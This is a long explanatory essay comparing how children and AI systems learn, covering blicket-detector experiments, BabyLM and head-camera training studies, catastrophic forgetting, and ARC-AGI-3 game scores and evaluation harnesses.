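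A different kind of program has done well on tests of expectations about people. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency held a competition to build machines with the common sense of an infant. A team led by Vikash Mansinghka at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology entered a system that succeeded 98% of the time on tasks based on infant development, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

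The system combines a neural network with a part that works backwards from what someone does to what they want. If a figure walks past a blue block and round a wall to get to a red one, it probably wants the red one, because otherwise it would have stopped sooner. The engineers gave this part the assumption that agents plan their actions to reach goals, so it did not have to learn this from experience. The system therefore did not learn from nothing, but infants may not either. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, who described the result, considers it a very simple first step.

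### Finding out what makes the machine light up

The blicket detector is a box that lights up or plays music when certain objects are on top of it. The experimenter tells a child that these objects are "blickets". Blickets look no different from the other objects, so the child can identify them only from what the box does. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues devised the detector and have used it with children as young as two.

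Some of the best evidence comes from cases in which children have to change their minds about an object without seeing it again. Suppose that one object in three is a blicket and that a single blicket is enough to light the box. A child sees two objects, A and B, on the box together, and the box lights up. Before that, there were four possibilities:

- both are blickets: 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9
- only A is: 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9
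- only B is: 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9
- neither is: 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9

The light rules out the last case. The probabilities of the other three add up to 5/9, so dividing each by 5/9 gives new probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. B is a blicket in the first and third cases, so the probability that B is a blicket has risen from 1/3 to 3/5.

Now the experimenter puts A on the box alone. If the box stays dark, A is not a blicket, so B must be, and its probability rises to 1. If the box lights up, "only B" is ruled out. That leaves "both", which had a probability of 1/5, and "only A", which had a probability of 2/5. B is a blicket only in the first case, so its probability falls to 1/3. This is the value it started with, because A accounts for the light and the child has learned nothing about B.

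A learner that only counted how often each object was on the box when it lit up would miss this. B's count is the same in both cases, because it was on the lit box once and was absent from the second trial. David Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik found in 2004 that three- and four-year-olds distinguished the two cases. Four-year-olds also took into account whether blickets were common or rare, as the calculation requires, because B's probability returns to its starting value.

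In 2006, Sobel and Natasha Kirkham tested toddlers. The 24-month-olds made inferences similar to those of older children, but the 19-month-olds did not. Eight-month-olds seemed to make such inferences when the researchers tracked their gaze instead of having them search by hand. The 19-month-olds may therefore have failed because of how they had to answer, as a language model can.

Any programmer can write the calculation above in a few lines, so it is not an obstacle for machines in general. It is also a small equation for one piece of a toddler's reasoning, which contradicts the broadest form of claim 2. The equation does not show whether children do anything like this sum in their heads, and some more elaborate theories of association also predict that B should lose credit when A lights the box alone.

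Finding out how the box works is harder. It might need two blickets at once, for example. Christopher Lucas and colleagues showed in 2014 that four- and five-year-olds were more willing than adults to learn this unusual rule and apply it to new objects. Adults tended to stick to the idea that one blicket is enough, even when the evidence was against it.

Language models resemble the adults. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave them a text version of the test in which they could choose which objects to try. The models reliably found the blickets when one was enough to activate the box, but they had systematic trouble when two were needed, and did worse as the number of objects grew. This bias appeared across model families and sizes. It shrank considerably when the researchers had a model list possible rules and eliminate them one by one.

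The test was entirely in text, so problems with encoding or perceiving images can't explain these failures. The improvement from listing rules suggests that the models could use the evidence but didn't consider enough explanations unprompted. The models of early 2025 were worse than four-year-olds at finding the unusual rule, but adults miss it too, so missing it doesn't put the models below human level.

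### Gopnik's distinction between truth and transmission

Gopnik thinks results like these reflect a difference in what children and language models do. In a 2023 paper with Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she argues that language models are cultural technologies, comparable to writing or libraries, which pass on what people have already found out. Children also learn from others, but they try to discover what is true of the world by acting on it and seeing what happens, whereas a model that predicts text is trained only to match what people wrote.

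Three researchers asked children and language models how to draw a circle without a pair of compasses, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with compasses, but the teapot has a round base to draw around. Children aged three to seven usually chose the teapot. Several language models of the time did worse, though they were good at saying which objects normally go together. Text contains many sentences that mention rulers and compasses together, but very few about drawing around a teapot.

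The 2023 paper's title says that models cannot do such things "(yet)". In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) still sees a gap between children and AI.

One reply is that her description fits only some software. Engineers can train an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, to explore. A common method is to have the agent predict what each action will do and give it a larger reward when it is wrong, so it keeps going to places where it predicts poorly. This works well in some video games, but it has a well-known flaw. If there is a television showing random static, the agent may stay in front of it forever, because it can't predict the static. Rewarding the agent for *improving* its predictions works better, since its predictions of static can't improve.

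In a study that the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe described, 144 babies watched animated animals that repeated, with an occasional new one mixed in. The babies looked longer at the new animals than at the familiar ones, in a pattern that matched a mathematical model of rational exploration, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. In 2022, Kosoy and colleagues put children and learning agents in the same virtual blicket world and found that the children and agents explored it in significantly different ways.

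Language models have also changed since Gopnik set out her view. Developers now commonly add training by trial and error, as Chen and colleagues did with their puzzles, which rewards a model for right answers whether or not anyone has written them down. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on unfamiliar games in which the player has to explore and work out the goal. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

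This seems to be more than passing on what people wrote. If the games were really new to Astra, its training text did not contain their rules, and it had to act to discover them. The result does not show how Astra acquired the skill, and a turn-based game is far more orderly than a playroom. But the result is strong evidence that software built on a language model can find things out by experiment.

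The psychologist Laura Schulz emphasises that children, unlike these machines, invent their own problems. Nobody has ever told a toddler to put clothespins on a cat, she points out, yet children do things like that every day. Astra had to infer the goal of each game, but the game's designers had set that goal, and an engineer had programmed the surprise-seeking agent to seek surprise. One could object that evolution gave children their curiosity in much the same way. A better test than arguing over where the goals came from would be to leave an agent for an hour with a box of unfamiliar objects and no score, then see what it had learned to do with them.

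## Training machines on a child's share of experience

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people to work out unfamiliar games, but it had first read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. Its results are therefore little evidence of whether a machine can meet the experience standard, which requires it to gain the same skill from comparable experience. To apply that standard, several groups have trained networks on roughly what a child hears and sees.

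### How much a child gets

Toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing around 10 to 30 million words, according to the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, quoted in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The best recordings are consistent with this estimate. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded eight children at home for most of their first 1,000 days and collected 6 to 27 million words for each.

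In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that children can acquire language from less than 100 million words, and that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Developers now use more than that. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token, this is 27 trillion words:

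- 27 trillion ÷ 30 million = 900,000 times what a toddler has heard
- 27 trillion ÷ 10 million words a year = 2.7 million years of listening

Those figures exaggerate the gap in one respect, because Qwen3's text covers 119 languages and a great deal of computer code and science, far more than a toddler learns. A fairer comparison would count the words a network needs to reach a toddler's level.

For sight, the imbalance can go the other way, because a network that learns only from children's head-camera video has seen much less than any toddler. By the age of two, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had 8,760 waking hours. The largest collection of head-camera video, BabyView, had about 868 hours in its 2025 release, or a tenth of that. The video comes from 34 children, who contributed about 26 hours each on average. One child contributed 132 hours, or 1.5% of a two-year-old's waking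 time.

### Grammar from 100 million words

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares the size of these datasets to what a child hears up to the age of 13, so the larger one contains more words than a toddler would have heard. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the text that the organisers supply includes about 29 million words of speech addressed to children, along with film subtitles, children's stories and simplified Wikipedia articles. Models may go through it at most ten times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules limit the number of words but not the amount of computing.

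The main grammar test uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. These two sentences differ only in the last word, so the model has to give "bark" a higher probability than "barks". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get this wrong, because "gate" is singular.

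In the third round, whose results came out in November 2025, some entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. This is strong evidence that a network can learn a good deal of English grammar from a child's share of words, without anyone building the grammar in.

The same models are much weaker at other tasks. They fell short of both Llama and people on tasks that involve reading a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of everyday knowledge, they scored only a little above the 50% that guessing would give. A study that received an award from Charpentier and colleagues tested how well such models detect breaches of the ordinary rules of conversation, such as being truthful and relevant, and found that models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

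Judging sentences is also easier than producing them. Frank says that if you train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid".

The most important shortfall for claim 1 is in-context learning. The organisers hoped to test the models by putting instructions and examples in their input, but concluded that the models had seen too little text to learn robustly this way. They cite earlier research in which the necessary parts of a network formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or roughly 2 to 4 billion words. Ten passes through the BabyLM text come to 1 billion words. A chatbot can therefore learn what a "dorvel" is from a single conversation only because it has already read far more than a child hears, whereas toddlers pick up new words in conversation without that preparation.

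This limit may not be permanent. Charpentier and colleagues hope for methods that produce in-context learning from less text. But progress between rounds has been uneven. In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, reached 63.0. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Only four participants entered that track, so the lack of progress may reflect too few attempts. In the smaller track, a new method that concentrates on the words that are hardest for a model to predict narrowly beat GPT-BERT.

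Many BabyLM entrants tried to imitate childhood by ordering their training text from easy to hard, but changes to the network or its training goal worked better. The 2026 round has the theme of going beyond English, according to *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), and ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop* describes a new track with text in three languages.

### Finding words in speech

BabyLM models receive text with consistent spelling and spaces between the words, while a baby hears continuous sound and has to discover where the words are. Raviv and colleagues tested whether a network could do this with the speech from a single home. Their network started with random weights and went through each child's recordings in order, one day at a time. One part learned to sort the sound into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learned to predict the next unit.

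After training on 24 months' worth of speech from one home, the network had units that corresponded to 38 of the 39 English speech sounds on the researchers' list. It had also learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard list of early vocabulary. Across the eight children, the networks and the children reached the same points in vocabulary growth about 22 days apart on average.

That match is less impressive than it sounds. Raviv and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, the amount of repetition and the frequency of updates separately for each child, which accounts for some of the agreement in timing. They also measured word learning differently in the children and the network. Parents reported which words their child understood, while the network was credited with a word once it had confidently predicted the word's sounds at least 15 times. Predicting the end of "banana" doesn't require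 knowing what a banana is. The network's input was also easier to process than what the children heard, because the researchers replaced the recordings with clean computer-generated speech made from transcripts.

The network learned far fewer words when it heard less speech. With a tenth of the speech, or just under an hour a day, it learned none of the 649 words by 24 months. With 30%, it learned 80. It also did well only when it went over the same speech about 25 to 30 times, which the researchers liken to the replay of memories during sleep. The BabyLM organisers regard dozens of repeated exposures as implausible for a child. But repetition adds no new information, so it is reasonable to count it as part of how the network learns and not as extra experience.

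### Word meanings from a head camera

Learning what "ball" means requires connecting the word with balls. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a network to do this with 61 hours of video from one child's head camera, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered less than 1% of the child's waking time. The camera captured about 250,000 words, or 68 a minute, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. The article describes these as different words, but the count must include repeats.

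The method, called contrastive learning, uses two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the words spoken at that moment. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the words come from the same moment, and less alike when they do not. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the list for "ball" becomes more like the lists for frames that contain balls. Vong emphasised that the network had no built-in clues about how language works.

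The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the child's own videos. It chose the right frame about 62% of the time for 22 common words, where guessing would give 25%. With photographs of objects on a plain background, it was right only about 35% of the time. So it had learned some meanings from very little data, but they depended heavily on how things looked in one child's home. The network received transcripts of the speech, so it did not have to find the words in the sound.

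Two years later, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, tried a harder version with 863 hours of BabyView video. They trained one network by the contrastive method, with added practice at images and text separately, and another to write captions. Neither could use any other data. The test has about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, with words from each network's own training material. Guessing scores 50%. The researchers also trained the same networks on similar amounts of other material:

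| Training material | Contrastive network | Captioning network |
|---|---|---|
| Video from children's head cameras | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Video from adults' wearable cameras | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| How-to videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| The same, with half the captions shuffled | 64.6% | 55.3% |
| The same, with three-quarters shuffled | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| The same, with all the captions shuffled | 48.8% | 49.4% |

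The networks learned almost nothing about words from the children's video. This seems to contradict Vong's result because the tests differ. On unfamiliar photographs, Vong's network scored about 35% with four choices. A network that had learned the answers to 13% of questions and picked at random on the rest would get that score, and it would get about 57% with two choices. That is not far above the 53.4% that the contrastive network of Lin and colleagues got on nouns and adjectives. On unfamiliar photographs, Vong's network largely loses the advantage of being tested on frames from the same home as its training video.

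Lin and colleagues blame the weak connection between what people say around a child and what the child can see. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may say "Where are your shoes?" because no shoes are in sight. To measure the connection, the researchers used an existing network to score how well each piece of speech fitted its frame, and compared these scores with those for random pairings. Their measure is 0 if the two sets of scores look the same and 1 if they do not overlap. It was 0.92 for the captioned photographs, 0.19 for the how-to videos and 0.01 for the children's video.

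When captions are shuffled so that only a quarter are right, the word "ball" still comes with a ball at least 25% of the time. That is a strong clue if balls appear in only 2% of photographs overall, and the contrastive network scored 61.2% using such clues. This suggests that poor matching alone could explain a score of 53.6% only if well under a quarter of what people said fit the picture. That may be true of life with a baby, but blurred frames and the sameness of most homes probably contribute to the low score too.

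### Learning to see from the same video

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) also used BabyView in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, and got much better results by leaving out the words. Their network learns from pairs of frames less than half a second apart. It is given all of the first frame and a random 10% of the second, and predicts the rest. The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the visible patches of the second mainly show what has moved.

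Once it can do this, the network can answer questions it wasn't trained on. To find the edges of a cup, for example, the researchers tell the network that one small patch of the cup has shifted slightly to the right and see what it predicts. If it has learned that objects hold together, it predicts that the whole cup will move and the table will stay where it is, so the pixels that move show where the cup is. The system is a world model in a limited sense, because it predicts the effect of a nudge, although it has never moved an object itself.

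After training on the 868 hours, the network judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy. It rivalled some systems trained on human labels at following movement and picking out objects, though the best system was slightly better at picking out objects. It scored close to 100% on most kinds of question about what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or lets go of something. That test is fairly lenient, since a prediction passes if it is closer to what happened than the starting picture was.

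The network did nearly as well when it learned from the 132 hours of video from one child, even when it went through the video only once, roughly in the order the child experienced it. This is unusual because networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones.

The network compares only two frames and has no memory beyond them, so it cannot keep track of a hidden object, something the infants in the drawbridge experiment apparently did at five months. It also has no vocabulary. Aw and colleagues had no scores from children on the same tests, so they used the best specialised software as a stand-in for human ability.

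Together, the two BabyView studies show that the video contains enough information to learn a good deal about movement, depth and objects, but the methods Lin and colleagues tried learned very little about words from it. When Aw and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2, a successor to the network that distinguished impossible videos from possible ones, on BabyView, it did much worse than their own network on the questions about hands and objects. So when a network fails with as much data as a child gets, that is evidence against its method, but only weak evidence against machine learning as a whole. The evidence is even weaker when the network has had a tenth of a toddler's experience or less, as in all of these video studies.

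Success at equal data is easier to interpret. It shows that the experience contains enough information to learn the skill, and that a learner with no more built in than the model can extract it. It does not show that children learn the skill the same way.

### What evolution supplies

A newborn's brain already has useful structure, unlike a network with random weights. Tenenbaum makes a strong version of this claim in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*: "We start out intelligent at simple things". If evolution supplied much of a child's ability, counting only the words and hours since birth makes the child look like a more efficient learner than it is.

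There is a limit to how much evolution can pass on. Khan and Venkatesan, in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, give the human genome 3.2 billion base pairs and the brain about 100 trillion synapses, roughly twice the illustrative figure used earlier. Each base pair is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits. So we can compare the size of the genome with the size of a complete list of connections:

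- genome: 3.2 billion × 2 bits = 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes
- list of connections: 100 trillion × 36 bits = 3,600 trillion bits, or 450 terabytes

The human genome is more than 500,000 times too small to list every connection in an adult brain. Neurons connect mostly to others nearby, which would shorten the list, but nowhere near enough. This mismatch is called the genomic bottleneck. Evolution can pass on rules for how a brain grows and learns, but not the detailed wiring of an adult brain.

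A simple built-in rule can make a large difference to how well a network performs. In the Stanford network, the rule that hides 90% of the second frame and none of the first takes only a few lines of code, but the network did substantially worse when Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames. The researchers also wrote the short procedures that query the network, such as moving one patch of a cup, and suggest that evolution may have wired something similar into the brain. On this view, engineers who build in such rules are supplying part of what evolution supplied to the brain, and it would be unfair to disqualify the network for that. Building in a list of what cups and tables look like would be different.

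### Choosing what to look at

Children also choose much of what they experience. Caroline Rowland, a specialist in child language, stresses in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* that children explore objects with their hands and mouths, crawl towards new toys and point at what interests them. A head camera captures part of this because it turns with the child's head, but a network that learns from the recording cannot pick up a cup to see what is underneath.

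In a classic 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as they approached a surface, but the ones in the basket did not. The kittens needed to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight.

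Like the kitten in the basket, all the networks in this section learn only by watching. The Stanford network still learned to judge depth, so watching is enough to learn some visual skills, but nobody has shown that it is enough to learn to use them.

Adults also adapt what they say to the child. They may name a toy the child is holding, follow the child's gaze or correct a mistake. Lin and colleagues suspect that gaze and pointing are among the clues their networks lacked. In 2025, BabyLM tried a simple kind of teaching by letting a small model get feedback from a larger one. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story, and the larger model scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The entry averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, against 63.0 for GPT-BERT, which learned from text alone. This is a poor test of what parents do, since neither model had visual input.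 The larger model was also trained on far more than 100 million words, so its scores gave the small model some benefit from that extra data.

### Robots and the toddler barrier

The obvious way to supply the missing choice and teaching is to give the learner a body, as developmental robotics tries to do. Researchers start with a robot that has a few built-in abilities and let it develop more by exploring and interacting with people. A robot might first learn to reach, then use reaching to find out which things roll, and later learn the word "roll" from someone watching.

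Mark Stefik and Robert Price reviewed this approach in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023). They concluded that projects have typically stopped short of the "toddler barrier", the level of a child of about two who does not yet speak fluently. They also describe a later "reading barrier", at which a robot would have to learn from written sources and judge them sceptically. Language models have access to a huge amount of written material, but they have not gone through the earlier stages.

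The toddler barrier describes how far projects had got. Stefik and Price do not present it as a law, and they think the approach may have more potential than the mainstream ones. The record still gives some support to claim 1, because these robots come closest to learning as a child does, and none had reached a toddler's level by 2023.

Progress is also slow because collecting experience in the real world takes so long. A robot that explores for 12 hours a day needs two years to collect a two-year-old's 8,760 hours, and if the experiment fails, the next one takes another two years. Twenty-four robots that shared what they learned could collect the same hours in a month. But the experience would be split among 24 bodies, and no robot would have spent two years with people who knew it and remembered what it had learned the day before.

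## Testing whether software can learn something new after training

A deployed model can adapt to something new in two ways. It can use its current input, including any notes that the surrounding software saved earlier, or its weights can change. A language model playing an unfamiliar game adapts in the first way when it writes "the red square opens the gap" and rereads that line on its next turn. It would adapt in the second way if a training procedure adjusted its weights after every game, so that it played better the next time even without notes.

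Notes are easy to add and correct, and they can't damage what the model has already learned. But the model's input has limited room, and a note helps only if the harness retrieves it when it's needed. Notes also suit facts better than skills. A person can write down the address of a bakery, but written instructions are little help in learning to ride a bicycle. Changing the model's weights can improve its skills, but it can also erase old ones.

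### Why new training erases old skills

Adding one weight to the program that learned the price of a cinema ticket is enough to show the problem. The program now multiplies the number of tickets by one weight and the number of boxes of popcorn by another, then adds the results. It has learned from orders without popcorn that a ticket costs 3 pounds, so its weights are 3 and 0. A box of popcorn costs 7 pounds, but the program isn't given that price. Its only new example is an order of one ticket and one box of popcorn for 10 pounds.

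The program guesses 3, which is 7 too low. The slope is the same for both weights:

2 × 1 × (3 − 10) = −14

Each step changes the weights by a twentieth of the slope, so the first step raises them from 3 and 0 to 3.7 and 0.7. They keep rising by equal amounts until they reach 6.5 and 3.5, which gives exactly 10 pounds for the new order. But the program now prices a ticket on its own at 6.50 pounds. Weights of 3 and 7 would have fitted both kinds of order. The procedure did not find them because the new example contained no evidence that a ticket alone still cost 3 pounds.

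Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *DYNA* (2026) explains that it also affects large language models when developers train them further, and reviews the usual remedies. One is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the program keeps seeing some orders without popcorn, its ticket weight settles at 3 and its popcorn weight at 7. Another is elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The penalty pulls the ticket weight back towards 3, so the popcorn weight changes instead and ends at 7.

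Both remedies work perfectly here because each weight affects only one skill. In a large network, many skills depend on the same weights, so a penalty strong enough to protect old skills can hinder learning new ones. Replay requires someone to keep the old examples and spend computation training on them again.

One of the best results of 2025 came from changing very few weights. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a language model a large set of memory slots and had it use only a few for any one input. To teach the model new facts, they changed only the slots that it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Ordinary further training on the new facts cut the model's score on an older set of questions by 89%, and LoRA, a common method that needs less computing, cut it by 71%. With the memory slots, the model learned the new facts equally well and its score fell by 11%.

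That is a big improvement, but repeated losses of 11% would compound. If each of ten batches of facts did the same damage, the model would keep only 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%, of its original score. The test also covered only facts, and the method may not work as well for skills.

For skills, the method of training may matter. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), a model learned seven tasks involving pictures, one after another. When it learned by copying example answers, it forgot earlier tasks badly. When it learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers (reinforcement learning, or RL), it did about as well as a model trained on all seven tasks together. This is probably because a model practising on its own answers doesn't have to change as much. But the finding is disputed, and the title of *RL Forgets! Towards Continual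 Policy Optimization* (2026) states the opposite.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites a newer method called FOREVER, which bases its replay of old examples on a forgetting curve, the pattern in which memories fade over time. It also cites work on "hidden forgetting", in which a model stays accurate on old tasks but its answers lose their grounding. For example, a model might still answer a question about a picture correctly without relying on the picture. A stable score on old tasks is therefore weaker evidence of retention than it seems.

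*DYNA* avoids forgetting by leaving the model's weights unchanged and keeping new facts in an external store, so the model loses nothing it learned in training. But the system must retrieve a new fact before it can use it, and the skills it applies to that fact no longer improve.

Test-time training is a compromise in which a program trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering it, and can discard the changes to its weights before the next puzzle. The method reached 53.5% on a private set of ARC puzzles in a 2024 competition. Changing weights can clearly help a program adapt, but a program that discards the changes does not accumulate learning the way a toddler does.

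### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small games that test learning on the spot. The foundation, which runs the ARC competitions, built the games in its own studio and has made 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things and seeing what happens.

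The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, the foundation divides a typical human number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. If people need 10 actions and the model takes 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15 and so on. A model that completed only the first three, with twice as many actions as people, would get:

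(1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25% = 10%

A model that completed only the easy opening level, as efficiently as people, would get 1/15, or 6.7%. When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored less than a tenth of that. The table shows how quickly this changed:

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's common one | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's common one | 7.8% |
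| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's common one | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's common one | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | With the provider's own features | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the paper's April revision. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 only at its "high" setting because time was short, so the model's best possible score may have been higher (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

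Nobody outside the companies knows what produced these gains. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's improvement, but The Decoder says targeted data labelling and training by trial and error are plausible causes. The foundation had already seen signs of specialised training on its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3, for example, once used the correct number-to-colour code in an ARC puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

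Models are unlikely to have memorised the answers to the private games, but practice on thousands of similar games could still have helped them. The scores would still have some value in that case, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games too. But the models would have been learning new games of a familiar kind, which is easier than learning something of an unfamiliar kind.

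### What a model can remember between turns

GPT-5.6 Sol did badly partly because of its harness. OpenAI found that the common harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids.

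OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised older history instead of deleting it. With this harness, the same model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in finding a test that gave its model a higher score, but the explanation is convincing, and ARC Prize later saw the same effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

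ARC Prize now reports two scores. With its Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses the provider's method for summarising long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, even "none". With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. Keeping its earlier work evidently affected Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did.

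The Standard scores allow a fair comparison of models from different companies because every model plays under the same conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which The Next Web had also published. Those scores came from different harnesses, and the comparable figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

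The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with bees or toddlers, since nobody would test a bee by erasing most of its memory between steps. The adapter also contains no strategies for particular games. Harnesses that do contain them can be very misleading. Researchers at Duke University did some of the adapting for the model when they designed one such harness. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but stayed at 0.0% on another.

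Astra also needed little experience. It averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after models could finish the games. But the measure doesn't count the computation used to choose each action. At its best setting, Astra cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Heavy computation would matter a great deal for a robot running on a battery, but it matters little under the experience standard, which concerns what a learner has to see and do.

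Vision may explain part of the early human advantage. *DiG-bench* (2026) adapted the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games to short strings of text. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. The text versions don't match the originals perfectly, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that the models' low scores in March were not purely failures to learn rules.

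In another test, reported by the software company Agno, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33% on the public games by itself and 96.42% after receiving notes from GPT-5.6 Sol. If the notes described the same games, this is closer to reading a walkthrough than to discovering the rules. Still, toddlers also learn a lot from what others tell them, and the model improved without any change to its weights.

Astra's success doesn't show whether software can keep learning for months. Everything it learned in these games was in its input and its harness, and it would have to start again without them. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

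### The argument from unseen video games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), and his colleagues argued in 2026 that games show how far AI still has to go. Programs have beaten champions at chess and Go, but each was an expert at one game. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case against the main methods:

- Agents that learn by trial and error may need millions or billions of plays, and moving objects or changing colours on the screen can be enough to defeat them.
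- Planning programs need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't provide.
- Language models need software written for a particular game, and they lack a way to build up knowledge over a long period of play.

Togelius and his colleagues write that if a language model is given a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure" (quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*).

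This is now false as a general statement. Astra completed nearly all of ARC Prize's private games, and the adapter had no game-specific software. OpenAI also points to a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. That is weaker evidence, because it is a single demonstration and players have written at length about the original Slay the Spire.

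The claim that language models can't build up knowledge during play is also too broad. A model can do so within one of these games if the harness preserves its work. It may not be able to over the tens of hours that some commercial games take, because a summary that loses one important detail early on could do a lot of harm later.

Togelius and his colleagues propose a much harder test than ARC-AGI-3. A system would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them, after only as much playing time as a person needs. Many of these games require fast reactions, involve movement in three dimensions or have no clear goal. ARC-AGI-3's turn-based grid puzzles have none of these difficulties, so Astra's score on them doesn't show that it would pass the harder test.

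At least one paper has tried something similar. *AI GameStore* (2026) generated 100 games based on the top charts of the two shops and had seven models play them in short episodes. The best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games. The paper came out in February, a month before ARC-AGI-3, on which scores were also close to zero at first. The result is good evidence about the models of early 2026, but weak evidence of what Astra could do with the same games.

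According to Popular Science, a curiosity-driven agent may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually understand even unfamiliar mechanics in under 10 hours. The comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because the key press count is high partly because the program acts 30 times a second. The playing times differ by only about a factor of four, and finishing a game takes more than understanding its mechanics.

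### Robots away from the factory line

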